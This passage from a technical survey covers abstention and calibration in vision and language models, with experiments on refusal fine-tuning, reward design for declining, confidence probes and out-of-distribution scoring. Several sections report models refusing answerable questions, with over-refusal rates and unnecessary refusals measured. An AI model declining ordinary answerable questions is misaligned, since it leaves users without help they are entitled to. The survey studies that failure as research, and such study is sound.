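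$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \left|\text{Abs}_k - \text{Abs}^*_k\right|$$

The table shows abstention rates (%) on the computer-generated recordings. The last row gives calculated values for a hypothetical model that always answers.

| | None replaced | One | Two | All three | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 15.8 |
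| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 2.0, step by step | 3.2 | 5.4 | 24.2 | 50.8 | 19.5 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 22.4 |
| A model that never abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |

Every model abstained more as the researchers replaced more channels, but none came close to matching the annotators. The models declined too often when one original channel remained and too rarely when none did. Gemini 2.5 had the lowest error, but it was only about a third lower than the error from never abstaining.

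The third and fourth rows show how the average can be misleading. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step before answering cut its abstention rate on fully replaced items from 81.4% to 50.8%. But its calibration error improved, because the model also stopped declining many items it could have answered. A user who fears wrong answers more than missing ones would prefer the model without step-by-step reasoning, despite its worse score. Like any comparison of overall rates, the measure also does not reflect which items the model declines.

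Excessive abstention is not clearly a fault when two channels have been replaced. If the text describes a guitar, the video shows a dog and the sound is thunder, nothing marks the text as the channel to trust. The annotators could still choose an answer if the options included the fact about guitars and nothing about dogs or thunder. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options for two of the models, accuracy on such items fell from about 66% to about 6%. Much of the evidence that makes these items answerable is therefore in the options, and a careful person without them might well decline to answer.

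The failure on fully replaced items is more serious because no option there has clear support. VideoLLaMA2 answered 85% of them. It gave the right response to only 16% of the items, but its mean token-level confidence was 73%. Gemini 2.5 gave the right response to 60%, with a mean confidence of 97%. Both models' confidence was far above their success rate, although high confidence is not wrong in itself here, because some of it was in decisions to abstain.

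Under step-by-step prompting, six of the eight models with available scores had a confidence of nearly 100% at every level of replacement. These models have usually written out their conclusion before they give the final letter, so the letter's probability likely reflects agreement with the preceding text more than the strength of the evidence.

These results concern conflict between channels rather than noise. The annotators checked that each replacement was clear and recognisable, so no channel looks or sounds damaged, and a model can detect the problem only by comparing channels. For the clinic, the equivalent would be a sharp photograph that arrives with another patient's notes. Al Nazi and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to gradual damage such as background noise or partial obstruction.

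### Can a model predict the effect of damage?

A model that could predict how much blur would lower its accuracy could ask for a better photograph before answering. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested whether models can make such predictions for several kinds of image damage. They showed each model three example questions with pictures at one level of damage and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would get right. They then compared the predicted drop in accuracy with the actual drop.

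Nearly all of the 25 open models in this part of the experiment predicted that their accuracy would fall when the picture was blurred or partly covered. Most predicted too large a drop, 23 of them for blurred pictures and 18 for partly covered ones. They often predicted that accuracy would fall to zero, but on multiple-choice questions it fell only to the level of guessing. A prediction of zero may therefore fairly reflect how little the model can get from the picture, even though it is a poor forecast of the model's score.

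With crowded pictures, by contrast, all 27 open models that Kim and Moon tested on counting underestimated how much their accuracy would drop as the number of objects grew, and 22 of them predicted almost the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Models can evidently describe what people commonly call damage, but they are worse at detecting difficulty when the picture is sharp.

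For nearly every model, the other models' average drop predicted its actual drop better than its own forecast did. Two recent commercial models, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, forecast almost as well as that average. Over blur, compression, obstruction and noise, their errors were 2 and 3 percentage points larger than the error from using the average, compared with 15 points for the open models. Newer systems may therefore forecast the effect of damage better than the older ones used in most of these experiments. However, a forecast for 100 questions does not show which of them a model should decline.

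### Did the model register the damage?

Testing whether a model detects bad input means checking whether anything measurable in the model changes. If a score changes but the answer doesn't, a developer may be able to use the score to decide when the model should abstain. If the score doesn't change, no threshold on it will help.

The POPE trials without pictures are the clearest case of degraded input changing a model's output probabilities without stopping it from answering. Lan and colleagues measured a decision margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". Without a picture, the models had little preference for either, but they still chose one when "unknown" was available. The margin also shrank when the researchers blacked out the object they were asking about, although the answer often stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original pictures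 that contained the object, 90% after the researchers covered its exact shape and 74% after they covered the whole rectangle around it.

Some of those answers are reasonable, since a black patch in the shape of a glove still looks like a glove. A threshold on the margin would catch at least some of the others. The number it catches depends on how well the margin ranks the answers, and a lower average margin does not show that.

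Kim and Moon provide further evidence that a model's answer probabilities can reflect errors that its stated predictions miss. They removed the part of each model's accuracy loss that the average loss of other models could explain. As picture resolution fell, the probability that a model assigned to its own answers had a correlation of 0.23 with the remaining loss. The correlation for its stated predictions was 0.13, which could be due to chance. A correlation of 0.23 is weak, and it describes groups of questions rather than individual ones. A developer could use it to learn that a model performs badly on small pictures, but not to decide which small pictures to refer.

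Information can also be present inside the model without affecting its scores. Zhou and colleagues used edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B usually gave the familiar number. They then trained small networks to read the count from the model's internal layers. In half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number (62.5% for the 7B version), they could read the correct one partway through the layers, before the familiar one replaced it. When they copied the internal state produced by the edited picture into a late layer while the model processed the normal picture, the model's preference moved towards the edited count. Copying early layers had little effect. These pictures were sharp, so the experiment doesn't establish that models also fail to use encoded information under blur.

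The unchanged answers in the blur experiment could belong in either group. A default "no" means that the blur affected the model but it had no better response, while "hay" at every blur level suggests that the picture never mattered much. Recording the probability of each answer at each level would help distinguish the two cases, because the probability of a default answer would probably fall as the blur increased.

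Other failures show little sign that the model detected the degraded input. On the video questions about what is visible, coverage at the fixed threshold stayed the same while errors nearly doubled. When the frames came from only half of the video, token-level confidence barely changed as accuracy fell. Al Nazi and colleagues found that when channels conflicted, models rarely checked whether the channels agreed and often combined unrelated material into a confident account. For missing video, Ortiz suggests monitoring the input directly by counting the frames and checking how much of the video they span.

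## Does a taught "I don't know" carry over to new questions?

A language model can face a shift even when its input is clean, because people may ask about subjects that its training examples didn't cover or phrase their questions differently. In 2020, Kamath and colleagues studied this problem as question answering under domain shift. They used a predictor separate from the model to decide when to abstain, based on features such as text length and the model's probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, call this approach selective answering.

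Refusal fine-tuning trains the model itself to decide whether to answer. In R-Tuning, for example, the model learns to express doubt about questions it previously got wrong. Those questions may also share features such as rare names or a particular phrasing, and the model may learn to react to those features instead.

### Unfamiliar names and false associations

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that models get facts wrong in two ways. A model may have nothing stored about an obscure person and name a plausible city when asked where that person was born. It may also answer "Chicago" when asked where Barack Obama was born, because it strongly associates him with that city. The same association would give the right answer to a different question about him.

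To separate associated errors from unassociated ones, the researchers had LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, complete 12,293 sentences about facts from a public database, and it got 3,506 right. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the words naming the subject and measured how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

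They then fine-tuned one copy of the model to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to repeat its original answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. On new questions, this copy refused 82% of those on which the original model had made unassociated errors, 28% of those on which it had made associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. With 200 questions in each group, the last two figures are too close to tell apart, so the copy had not learned to distinguish questions that produce associated errors from questions it could answer.

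A second copy, trained to refuse associated errors, refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones.

The first copy would still make far fewer mistakes than the original model. If its answers otherwise stayed the same, it would answer about 39% of the original 12,293 questions, and its error rate would fall from 71% to 49%. But associated errors would make up 43% of the remaining mistakes, up from 16%.

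#### Why one kind of error is easier to refuse

Cheang and colleagues attribute the difference to how a model recalls a fact. Early layers build up information about the subject, middle layers carry it to the last word of the prompt, and late layers turn it into an answer. They found that the model produces associated errors through the same steps as correct answers. In unassociated errors, little information about the subject reaches the last word, so the model's internal state there depends mostly on the wording of the sentence.

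The model's internal states for unassociated errors therefore resemble one another. At layer 25, their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 among associated errors and among correct answers. Fine-tuning can link "I don't know" to the cluster of unassociated errors, but associated errors don't form a similar cluster and largely overlap with correct answers. The model's representation of the subject also tended to be slightly weaker in unassociated errors, much as Kang and colleagues found weaker features for unfamiliar images.

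The same problem affects confidence scores. When LLaMA's answers were ranked by their probability, a correct answer had an 86% chance of ranking above an unassociated error, but only a 49% chance of ranking above an associated one, which is no better than a coin toss. Ranking them with a small classifier trained on the model's final internal state raised those chances to 93% for unassociated errors and 69% for associated ones.

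The sorting method explains part of this similarity because it selects errors that depend strongly on the subject, and correct answers also depend strongly on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but they found the same pattern when they disturbed other parts of the model. Their experiments cover only short factual completions in two fairly small open models, so longer answers may behave differently.

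Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects. Among roughly the most popular third of subjects, measured by Wikipedia page visits, 14% of LLaMA's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among the least popular subjects, the figures were 1% and 94%. Refusal fine-tuning may therefore look better on a test full of obscure names than it would with users who mostly ask about famous people and places.

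### Refusals tied to a topic or a wording

A model might also learn to refuse only the kinds of question in its refusal examples. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small language models trained on facts about invented people. Each person had six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. During fine-tuning, the models learned to answer questions about people who had appeared in their earlier training and to say "I don't know" about people who had not.

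The researchers varied how many of the six attributes appeared in the refusal examples, tested each attribute separately, and found no transfer between them. A model that has learned to decline when asked where an unfamiliar person was born may still answer when asked who employs them.

These models were trained on little besides invented profiles, so they may not have learned a general concept of an unknown person that could trigger refusal. A model trained on ordinary text could generalize better. The result still shows that a high refusal rate on one type of question doesn't guarantee a high rate on another, even when both concern the same unknown people.

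Wang, Dong and colleagues also linked surnames to attributes, so that people with a certain surname usually came from a certain city. As they strengthened the link, the models refused fewer questions about unfamiliar people and answered fewer questions correctly about familiar ones. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from unnecessary refusals. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

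The extra answers about strangers may be reasonable, and they are easier to justify than the unnecessary refusals about known people. If a surname determines the birth city 90% of the time and strangers follow the same pattern, a guess based on the surname will be right at least 90% of the time. Chow's rule would accept that guess if the penalty for abstaining were a fifth of the penalty for an error. The experiment counts the guess as a failure because "I don't know" is the only acceptable reply about a stranger.

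Wording had a similar effect. In another version of the experiment, the researchers linked one attribute to a fixed question template, but only in the refusal examples. As this link got stronger, the models refused fewer questions about strangers and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. The models had probably learned to treat the template as a sign to refuse, much as Thulasidasan and colleagues' image network treated a smudge. All the templates were clean sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how typing or speech-recognition errors affect refusal.

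#### Removing the instruction to refuse

Whether a model says "I don't know" can depend as much on the prompt as on the question. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model never declined to answer an unanswerable question, so its accuracy on those questions fell to zero.

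The failure is striking because half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. Reinforcement learning may explain it. This method rewards or penalises replies that the model itself produces, so if the model never refused without the instruction, training had no such refusals to reward. The model may also have sensibly learned to refuse only when told to. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe the result briefly and without detailed figures, so it is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that precedes every conversation.

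### Caution that did carry over

The main experiment in the same paper had more encouraging results. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, two models that already reasoned step by step. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. The training data included trivia questions from TriviaQA but nothing from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The table below gives coverage and selective risk, calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

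| Model and test | Coverage before | Coverage after | Selective risk before | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 98% | 74% | 63% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 100% | 74% | 66% | 39% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 53% | 16% | 96% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 73% | 15% | 96% | 88% |

Both models declined much more often on SimpleQA after training, so the tendency to decline did transfer. But only 12 to 13% of their remaining answers were right. The reward helps explain this low accuracy, because it gives a higher expected score for answering than for declining whenever the chance of being right is above 10%.

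Models also quickly learn to refuse. MiMo's rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while most of its gain in accuracy came later. An early drop in errors may therefore only mean that the model has started declining more questions.

Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the unanswerable questions in the Self-Aware question set rose from 54% to 97%. As with the tests of R-Tuning, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wang, Yang and colleagues also report that caution learned on short answers carried over to long ones, with Qwen3-4B declining about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a test of long factual answers. That conclusion is less certain because the models also trained on long answers. The reward for long answers depended on whether every claim was supported, and a refusal contains no claims that could be wrong.

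### Grading how well the model knows each fact

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces R-Tuning's split between known and unknown questions with a score. A small model, Llama 3.2-3B, answers each training question five times, with different example questions in the prompt each time, and a larger model judges the answers. The knowledge score $K$ is the share that are right. Each question then counts in training with a weight of

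$$w = \frac{5K + 1}{6}$$

A question the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right, 1/6. For questions with a score of zero, the training target is the correct answer followed by a special "I don't know" marker. The model learns to answer first and then flag the answer as doubtful, so anyone who wants abstention has to withhold the flagged answers.

The researchers trained models with this method and with R-Tuning on the same general, medical and scientific questions. They then tested both on RefuNQ and SelfAware, which contain answerable and unanswerable questions from outside the training data. All figures are percentages.

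| Measure | RefuNQ, R-Tuning | RefuNQ, weighted | SelfAware, R-Tuning | SelfAware, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers wrongly flagged | 73.3 | 19.7 | 70.7 | 17.1 |
| Flagged answers that were wrong | 81.6 | 91.0 | 74.7 | 87.5 |
| Answerable questions flagged | 87.8 | 47.1 | 87.0 | 42.0 |
| Unanswerable questions flagged | 95.4 | 66.8 | 77.7 | 16.2 |

By the first two measures, the weighted method is clearly better on both sets. R-Tuning flagged more than 70% of the answers it got right, so a system that withheld flagged answers would lose most of its correct ones. The paper's combined score, which rewards flags on wrong answers and penalises flags on right ones, rose from −1.9 to 5.7 on RefuNQ and from −2.0 to 9.9 on SelfAware.

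The last two rows show that on SelfAware, the weighted model was less likely to flag unanswerable questions (16%) than answerable ones (42%). R-Tuning had the same fault to a smaller degree. The first two rows don't show this because they appear to cover only answerable questions. On SelfAware, for example, the published accuracy and flag rates give 87% for the second row with only answerable questions included, but a noticeably lower figure with all questions included.

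The failure may come from the training, which taught the model to flag facts it could not recall. But a question can also be unanswerable because nobody knows the answer or because it rests on a false assumption. On RefuNQ, the method still separated the two groups better than R-Tuning did, with a gap of 20 percentage points instead of 8.

Another test added a passage of relevant information to the prompt, which the training prompts had not included. On a test set of general questions, the share of right answers that the weighted model flagged fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. The share of flags that fell on wrong answers also dropped, from 92% to 69%, but there were fewer wrong answers to flag. The published scores imply that the model got at least 58% of the questions right with the passage, compared with 30% without it. The model therefore adjusted its flags to the new evidence, even though the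 prompt format was unfamiliar.

### Teaching abstention or adding it afterwards

A developer could use selective answering instead of refusal training. The two are hard to compare because a model that declines more often usually makes fewer errors, even if it chooses badly what to decline. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions, then compared their selective risk.

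They also separated two ways in which training can reduce risk. A model may give better answers, or it may choose better which answers to withhold. If $r_0$ is the original error rate and $c$ is coverage, then

$$\text{risk} = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\, G_{\text{dis}}$$

$G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of refused questions that the model originally got wrong.

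Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects six of its answers and turns two correct answers wrong. The model also now declines 20 questions, 15 of which it had got wrong. That leaves $40 - 4 - 15 = 21$ errors among 80 answers, a risk of 26%. If training had not improved the answers, there would be 25 errors and the risk would be 31%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to three open models and three sets of factual questions. TruthRL, one of the abstention-trained systems, receives a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for declining. On average across the nine combinations, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. For selective answering, the figure was 84.6% with semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and 59.5% with the plain probability of the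 answer. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy came from improved answers, not from a better choice of what to decline.

This suggests training the model only to answer well, then adding a confidence score from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the answer is right. The table shows average selective risk for this approach and the alternatives.

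| Abstention-trained system | Its own risk | Probe on the starting model | Probe after accuracy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and the reinforcement-learning method UCPO did worse than a probe on the untouched starting model. TruthRL did better than that probe but slightly worse than a probe on a model trained for accuracy. Across three versions of TruthRL, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest lead.

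The three versions of TruthRL also show how hard it is to control a taught threshold. Their rewards for declining were −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A model that maximised its expected reward would answer when its chance of being right exceeded 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so coverage should differ greatly between the versions. But in eight of the nine combinations, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points.

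The researchers reset the threshold for every comparison, so these results favour selective answering as a way to rank answers but do not show that its threshold would work on unfamiliar questions. Better scores may also not solve the problem of false associations, since Cheang and colleagues found that methods that check several answers for consistency struggled to tell errors based on these associations from correct answers.

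### After further training

Developers often keep training a model after setting up its abstention. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training for accuracy raised it by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination. But for Llama-3.1-8B, confidence scores taken from the model's own outputs often became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A probe held up better, partly because the researchers refitted it after training.

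Zhang (2026) studied the same sequence in a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. Each multiple-choice question included a "none of the above" option. Zhang made questions unanswerable by removing the correct option, replacing all the options with unsuitable ones, or pairing the question with the wrong picture. A probe scored how answerable each question was, and the system switched its reply to "none of the above" if the score was below a threshold. Zhang set the threshold as high as possible without rejecting any correct answers in a calibration set.

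This system abstained on 67.85% of the unanswerable questions with the original model and 61.94% after the model had trained on answering questions. Zhang fitted a new probe and set a new threshold for each model, so the drop does not measure how an old probe deteriorates. Without a probe, the model's own abstention rate fell only from 56.43% to 54.63%. The rest of the drop may come from the strict threshold rule. The threshold depends on the lowest-scoring correct answer in the calibration set, so one unusual question can lower it for all the others.

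The abstention rate rose sharply, to 74.05%, when the rule allowed the loss of correct answers on up to 0.5% of the answerable calibration questions. At that setting, the system lost eight correct answers among 5,626 answerable test questions. With the probe's default threshold, the rate was 92.16%, but the system lost 298 correct answers.

Zhang then froze the models and thresholds and tested them on diagrams from a separate collection. The table gives abstention rates on unanswerable questions, followed by the number of correct answers lost. The first test had 5,626 answerable questions and the second had 912.

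| System | Original test | New diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| No added abstention | 54.6% / 0 | 21.7% / 0 |
| Probe, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.9% / 0 | 41.8% / 0 |
| Probe, 0.5% losses allowed | 74.1% / 8 | 66.1% / 0 |
| Fine-tuning with a picture–text matching signal | 64.7% / 62 | 33.3% / 7 |
| Ordinary refusal fine-tuning | 87.5% / 140 | 71.0% / 4 |

Every system abstained less often on the new diagrams, although the two tests also differed in their mix of unanswerable questions. Ordinary refusal fine-tuning still had the highest abstention rate. It lost only four correct answers and corrected five that the model had previously got wrong. This is some of the better evidence that taught abstention can carry over to new material. But the new questions were still multiple-choice and always offered "none of the above", so the model never had to abstain without being given that option.

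## What makes abstention hold up, and what can be guaranteed?

Training on sharp photographs doesn't discourage a network from giving confident answers to other inputs. The most direct fix is to also train the network on images that show nothing, penalising it for confident answers to them.

### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues, who proved that ReLU networks become fully confident as an input is scaled up, also proposed this repair. Their training loss is

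$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_k \log p_k(Z)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled images. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image, and the maximum is the network's highest softmax value for that image. With ten classes, this term is lowest when every class gets 0.1. Half of each training batch was noise, of the same smoothed kind that the researchers used to test ordinary networks.

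Random samples cover few of the possible noise images, so a second version of the training searches around each noise image for the one that the network classifies most confidently. The search changes each pixel value by at most 0.3, and training penalises the network's confidence on the image it finds. Each search takes 40 gradient steps, which makes training much slower.

The table shows how many images the CIFAR-10 network would answer at the threshold that 95% of clean test images pass.

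| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise penalty | Noise penalty with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise made in the same way | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 78.3% | 14.6% | 11.8% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 68.0% | 67.7% |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.1% |

The plain penalty worked perfectly on fresh noise of the same kind, but nearly every noise image passed after small changes chosen to raise confidence. Adding a search for such changes to training fixed this. The test used a stronger search than training did, with 200 steps, but it started from the same kind of noise and limited the size of the changes to the same 0.3.

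Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce on unfamiliar images when their structure is similar to that of the training images. On real photographs, both versions helped a great deal with house numbers but not at all with classrooms or CIFAR-100. A network trained on house numbers improved on all four sets of unrelated photographs, and the search version cut the share of CIFAR-10 images the network would answer from 34.8% to 14.0%.

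The networks had also not trained on overexposed noise. In the overexposure test by Hein and colleagues, training with the search cut the share of images that got over 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 99.9% to 50.2% for SVHN. Without limits on pixel values, scaling the images could still produce 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed for the CIFAR-10 network rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

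The penalty hardly affected accuracy on clean images, but none of these tests used damaged photographs of known objects. For such photographs, the training target of equal scores for all classes would often be wrong. It suits an image that shows nothing, but a dermatologist can still read a lesion in a slightly grainy photograph. The clinic would probably do better to train on grainy photographs with their real diagnoses, so that the network can learn how much grain lowers its chance of being right.

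Outlier exposure, a related method that penalises confidence on real but unrelated photographs instead of noise, may help with milder damage. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) reports that it had the lowest calibration error of the methods compared on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking, but it makes a fixed threshold more likely to hold.

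### An added class that outgrows the others

Penalising confidence on noise leaves the structure of the network unchanged, so its confidence still grows with the scale of the input. Rashid and colleagues changed the structure by adding a class for unfamiliar inputs. If $G(x)$ is the list of last-layer features, the logits are

$$z_k = w_k \cdot G(x) + b_k, \qquad z_{\text{extra}} = w_{\text{extra}} \cdot G(x)^2 + b_{\text{extra}}$$

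where the square applies to each feature separately and all the weights in $w_{\text{extra}}$ are positive. If every feature doubles, the weighted sum doubles for an ordinary class and quadruples for the extra one.

In an invented example, a photograph of a mole has features of strength $s$. The logit is $2s$ for mole, 0 for each of the other two diagnoses, and $0.1s^2 - 5$ for the extra class.

| Strength | Mole logit | Extra logit | Top class and its score |
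|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (badly blurred) | 1 | −5.0 | mole, 58% |
| 4 (clear) | 8 | −3.4 | mole, 99.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | mole, over 99.9% |
| 40 | 80 | 155 | extra, over 99.9% |

Rashid and colleagues proved that for a ReLU network and almost any input, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 as the input is scaled up. As in the proof by Hein and colleagues, the network eventually behaves like a single affine function. Its features then grow linearly with the scale and their squares grow quadratically, so the extra logit overtakes the rest. The theorem assumes that no two features grow at the same rate. This would exclude the common case where several units are switched off together, but the argument requires only one feature that keeps growing.

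The theorem does not specify how far an input must go before the extra class takes over. In the example, this happens at about five and a half times the normal strength, and until then the network classifies the input as a mole with near certainty. Blur, by contrast, often weakens features, as Kang and colleagues found, and the extra logit is lowest when all the features are zero. The system abstains on the badly blurred photograph only because the score for "mole" has dropped.

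The extra class's weights still have to be learned. Rashid and colleagues trained this class on 300,000 unrelated photographs. The table compares four CIFAR-10 networks, again by the share of unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar ones do. The plain extra class has an ordinary logit, without the square.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Plain extra class | Squared extra class |
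|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise multiplied by 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise shifted by 10,000 in a random direction | 99.7% | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Average of six sets within normal pixel limits | 51.1% | 11.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The first two rows confirm the theorem. The error margins for the plain extra class imply that it accepted all the extreme images in some of its five training runs and none in the others, so whether it rejected them depended on chance. The square made no difference on the four sets of pictures and two sets of noise in the last row. Most of the improvement over ordinary training therefore came from the unrelated photographs, not from the theorem.

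No valid image can be 10,000 times too bright, so the square matters more for inputs without fixed limits. A laboratory value entered in the wrong unit, for example, can be a thousand times too large.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, calibration error rose more steeply with the plain extra class than with most other methods. Corrupted photographs may resemble the unrelated ones used in training, which would lead the network to assign some images to the extra class when it could still have labelled them. The squared version did better, particularly when added to an already trained network, but outlier exposure did better still.

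### Comparing an input with past successes and failures

A class for unfamiliar images does not separate the familiar ones that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, address that problem with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the classifier is right about an input and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the probability density of $x$ among the inputs that the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ its density among those it gets wrong. The best confidence score is then

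$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

or any score that puts inputs in the same order.

Suppose two groups of photographs each contain 5% of all those the network gets right, but the first contains 1% of all those it gets wrong and the second contains 4%. Dividing the share of right answers by the share of wrong ones gives ratios of 5 and 1.25. A rule that accepts the second group and rejects the first could swap them, keeping as many right answers and letting through fewer errors. If no such swap can improve a rule, the rule must accept everything above some ratio and reject everything below it.

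If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, its true chance of being right about $x$ is

$$\frac{a\,p_c(x)}{a\,p_c(x) + (1-a)\,p_w(x)}$$

which increases with the ratio, so the lemma leads to the same order as Chow's rule. Softmax response also gives this order if its values are calibrated, and the margin does if, in addition, the top two classes hold nearly all the probability. Under noise, calibration often fails. Heng and Soh therefore estimate the ratio in another way, from labelled images on which they know whether the classifier was right.

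#### From densities to distances

Let $u$ be the distance, measured in the network's features, from a new image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images that the network labelled correctly. Let $v$ be the same distance for those it labelled wrongly. Where images are dense, the neighbours are close. With $D$ features, the estimated density is proportional to $1/u^D$ for right answers and $1/v^D$ for wrong ones, so the ratio of the two is proportional to $(v/u)^D$. The score

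$$s(x) = \log v - \log u$$

therefore puts images in the same order as the estimated ratio. A photograph at distance 2 from past successes and 6 from past failures scores 1.1, while one at distance 8 from both scores 0. In practice, Heng and Soh average the logarithms over the nearest 25 to 50 neighbours.

A second version assumes that, within each class, the features of right answers and of wrong answers each follow a bell-shaped distribution around their own centre. It compares an image's distance from the right-answer centres with its distance from the wrong-answer centres, adjusting for how widely the features vary in each direction. Heng and Soh expected this version to suit classifiers trained with softmax, and the neighbour version to suit CLIP, a model that matches images to text.

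They then combine distance with logits by adding the margin to the distance, multiplied by a constant that keeps either part from dominating. Their proof that the sum is optimal assumes that the true densities have exactly the form that makes it optimal, so the support for the combination comes from experiments.

#### Results under covariate shift

The next table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve in per cent, followed by a normalised version that is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one. The distance scores use class centres for EVA and neighbours for CLIP.

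| Network and test images | Softmax response | Margin | Distance | Distance plus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA, clean | 3.32 / 0.256 | 2.33 / 0.161 | 2.56 / 0.183 | 2.26 / 0.155 |
| EVA, clean and corrupted | 6.41 / 0.215 | 5.50 / 0.163 | 5.50 / 0.164 | 5.12 / 0.143 |
| EVA, clean and sketches | 8.15 / 0.319 | 5.90 / 0.197 | 5.76 / 0.189 | 5.45 / 0.172 |
| CLIP, clean | 9.08 / 0.542 | 4.83 / 0.246 | 4.60 / 0.230 | 3.98 / 0.187 |
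| CLIP, clean and corrupted | 15.1 / 0.328 | 12.6 / 0.226 | 12.1 / 0.207 | 11.3 / 0.175 |
| CLIP, clean and sketches | 12.3 / 0.524 | 6.84 / 0.234 | 7.55 / 0.272 | 6.13 / 0.196 |

The combined score ranked best in every row. Its lead over softmax response was large, but on the sets with corrupted images its area was only 7% smaller for EVA and 10% smaller for CLIP than that of the margin, which needs no stored examples.

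Neighbour distance worked better when it took into account whether the network had classified the neighbours correctly. For CLIP on clean and corrupted images, this version gave an area of 12.1%, compared with 16.7% for the ordinary distance, which measures only unfamiliarity (lower is better). This supports the argument by Liang and colleagues that an unfamiliar input is not the same as one the classifier gets wrong.

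The normalised figures for most scores did not get worse when Heng and Soh added corrupted images, which suggests that the larger areas mainly reflect lower accuracy. But a score may look better on a mixed set than on one where every image is equally grainy. Clean images are mostly easy and badly corrupted ones mostly hard, which makes right answers easier to tell from wrong ones in a mixed set.

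The gain was smaller on text. When a language model classified Amazon reviews, some from a shifted set, softmax response had an area of 13.9% and the best combination had 13.6%. That combination paired distance with softmax response because the margin did slightly worse than softmax response on this task. The clinic would therefore need validation data to choose which scores to combine.

It would also need examples of mistakes. CLIP gets about a fifth of clean ImageNet images wrong, but a network that has memorised its training set may make almost no errors on it, a difficulty that Mishra and colleagues identified for SelectiveNet. A separate labelled set would solve this, and it could be small. With 1% of the labelled images, the neighbour score plus the margin still beat the margin alone for CLIP on clean images, with an area of 4.58% against 4.83%. The version with class centres failed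 at that size, with an area of 10.5%.

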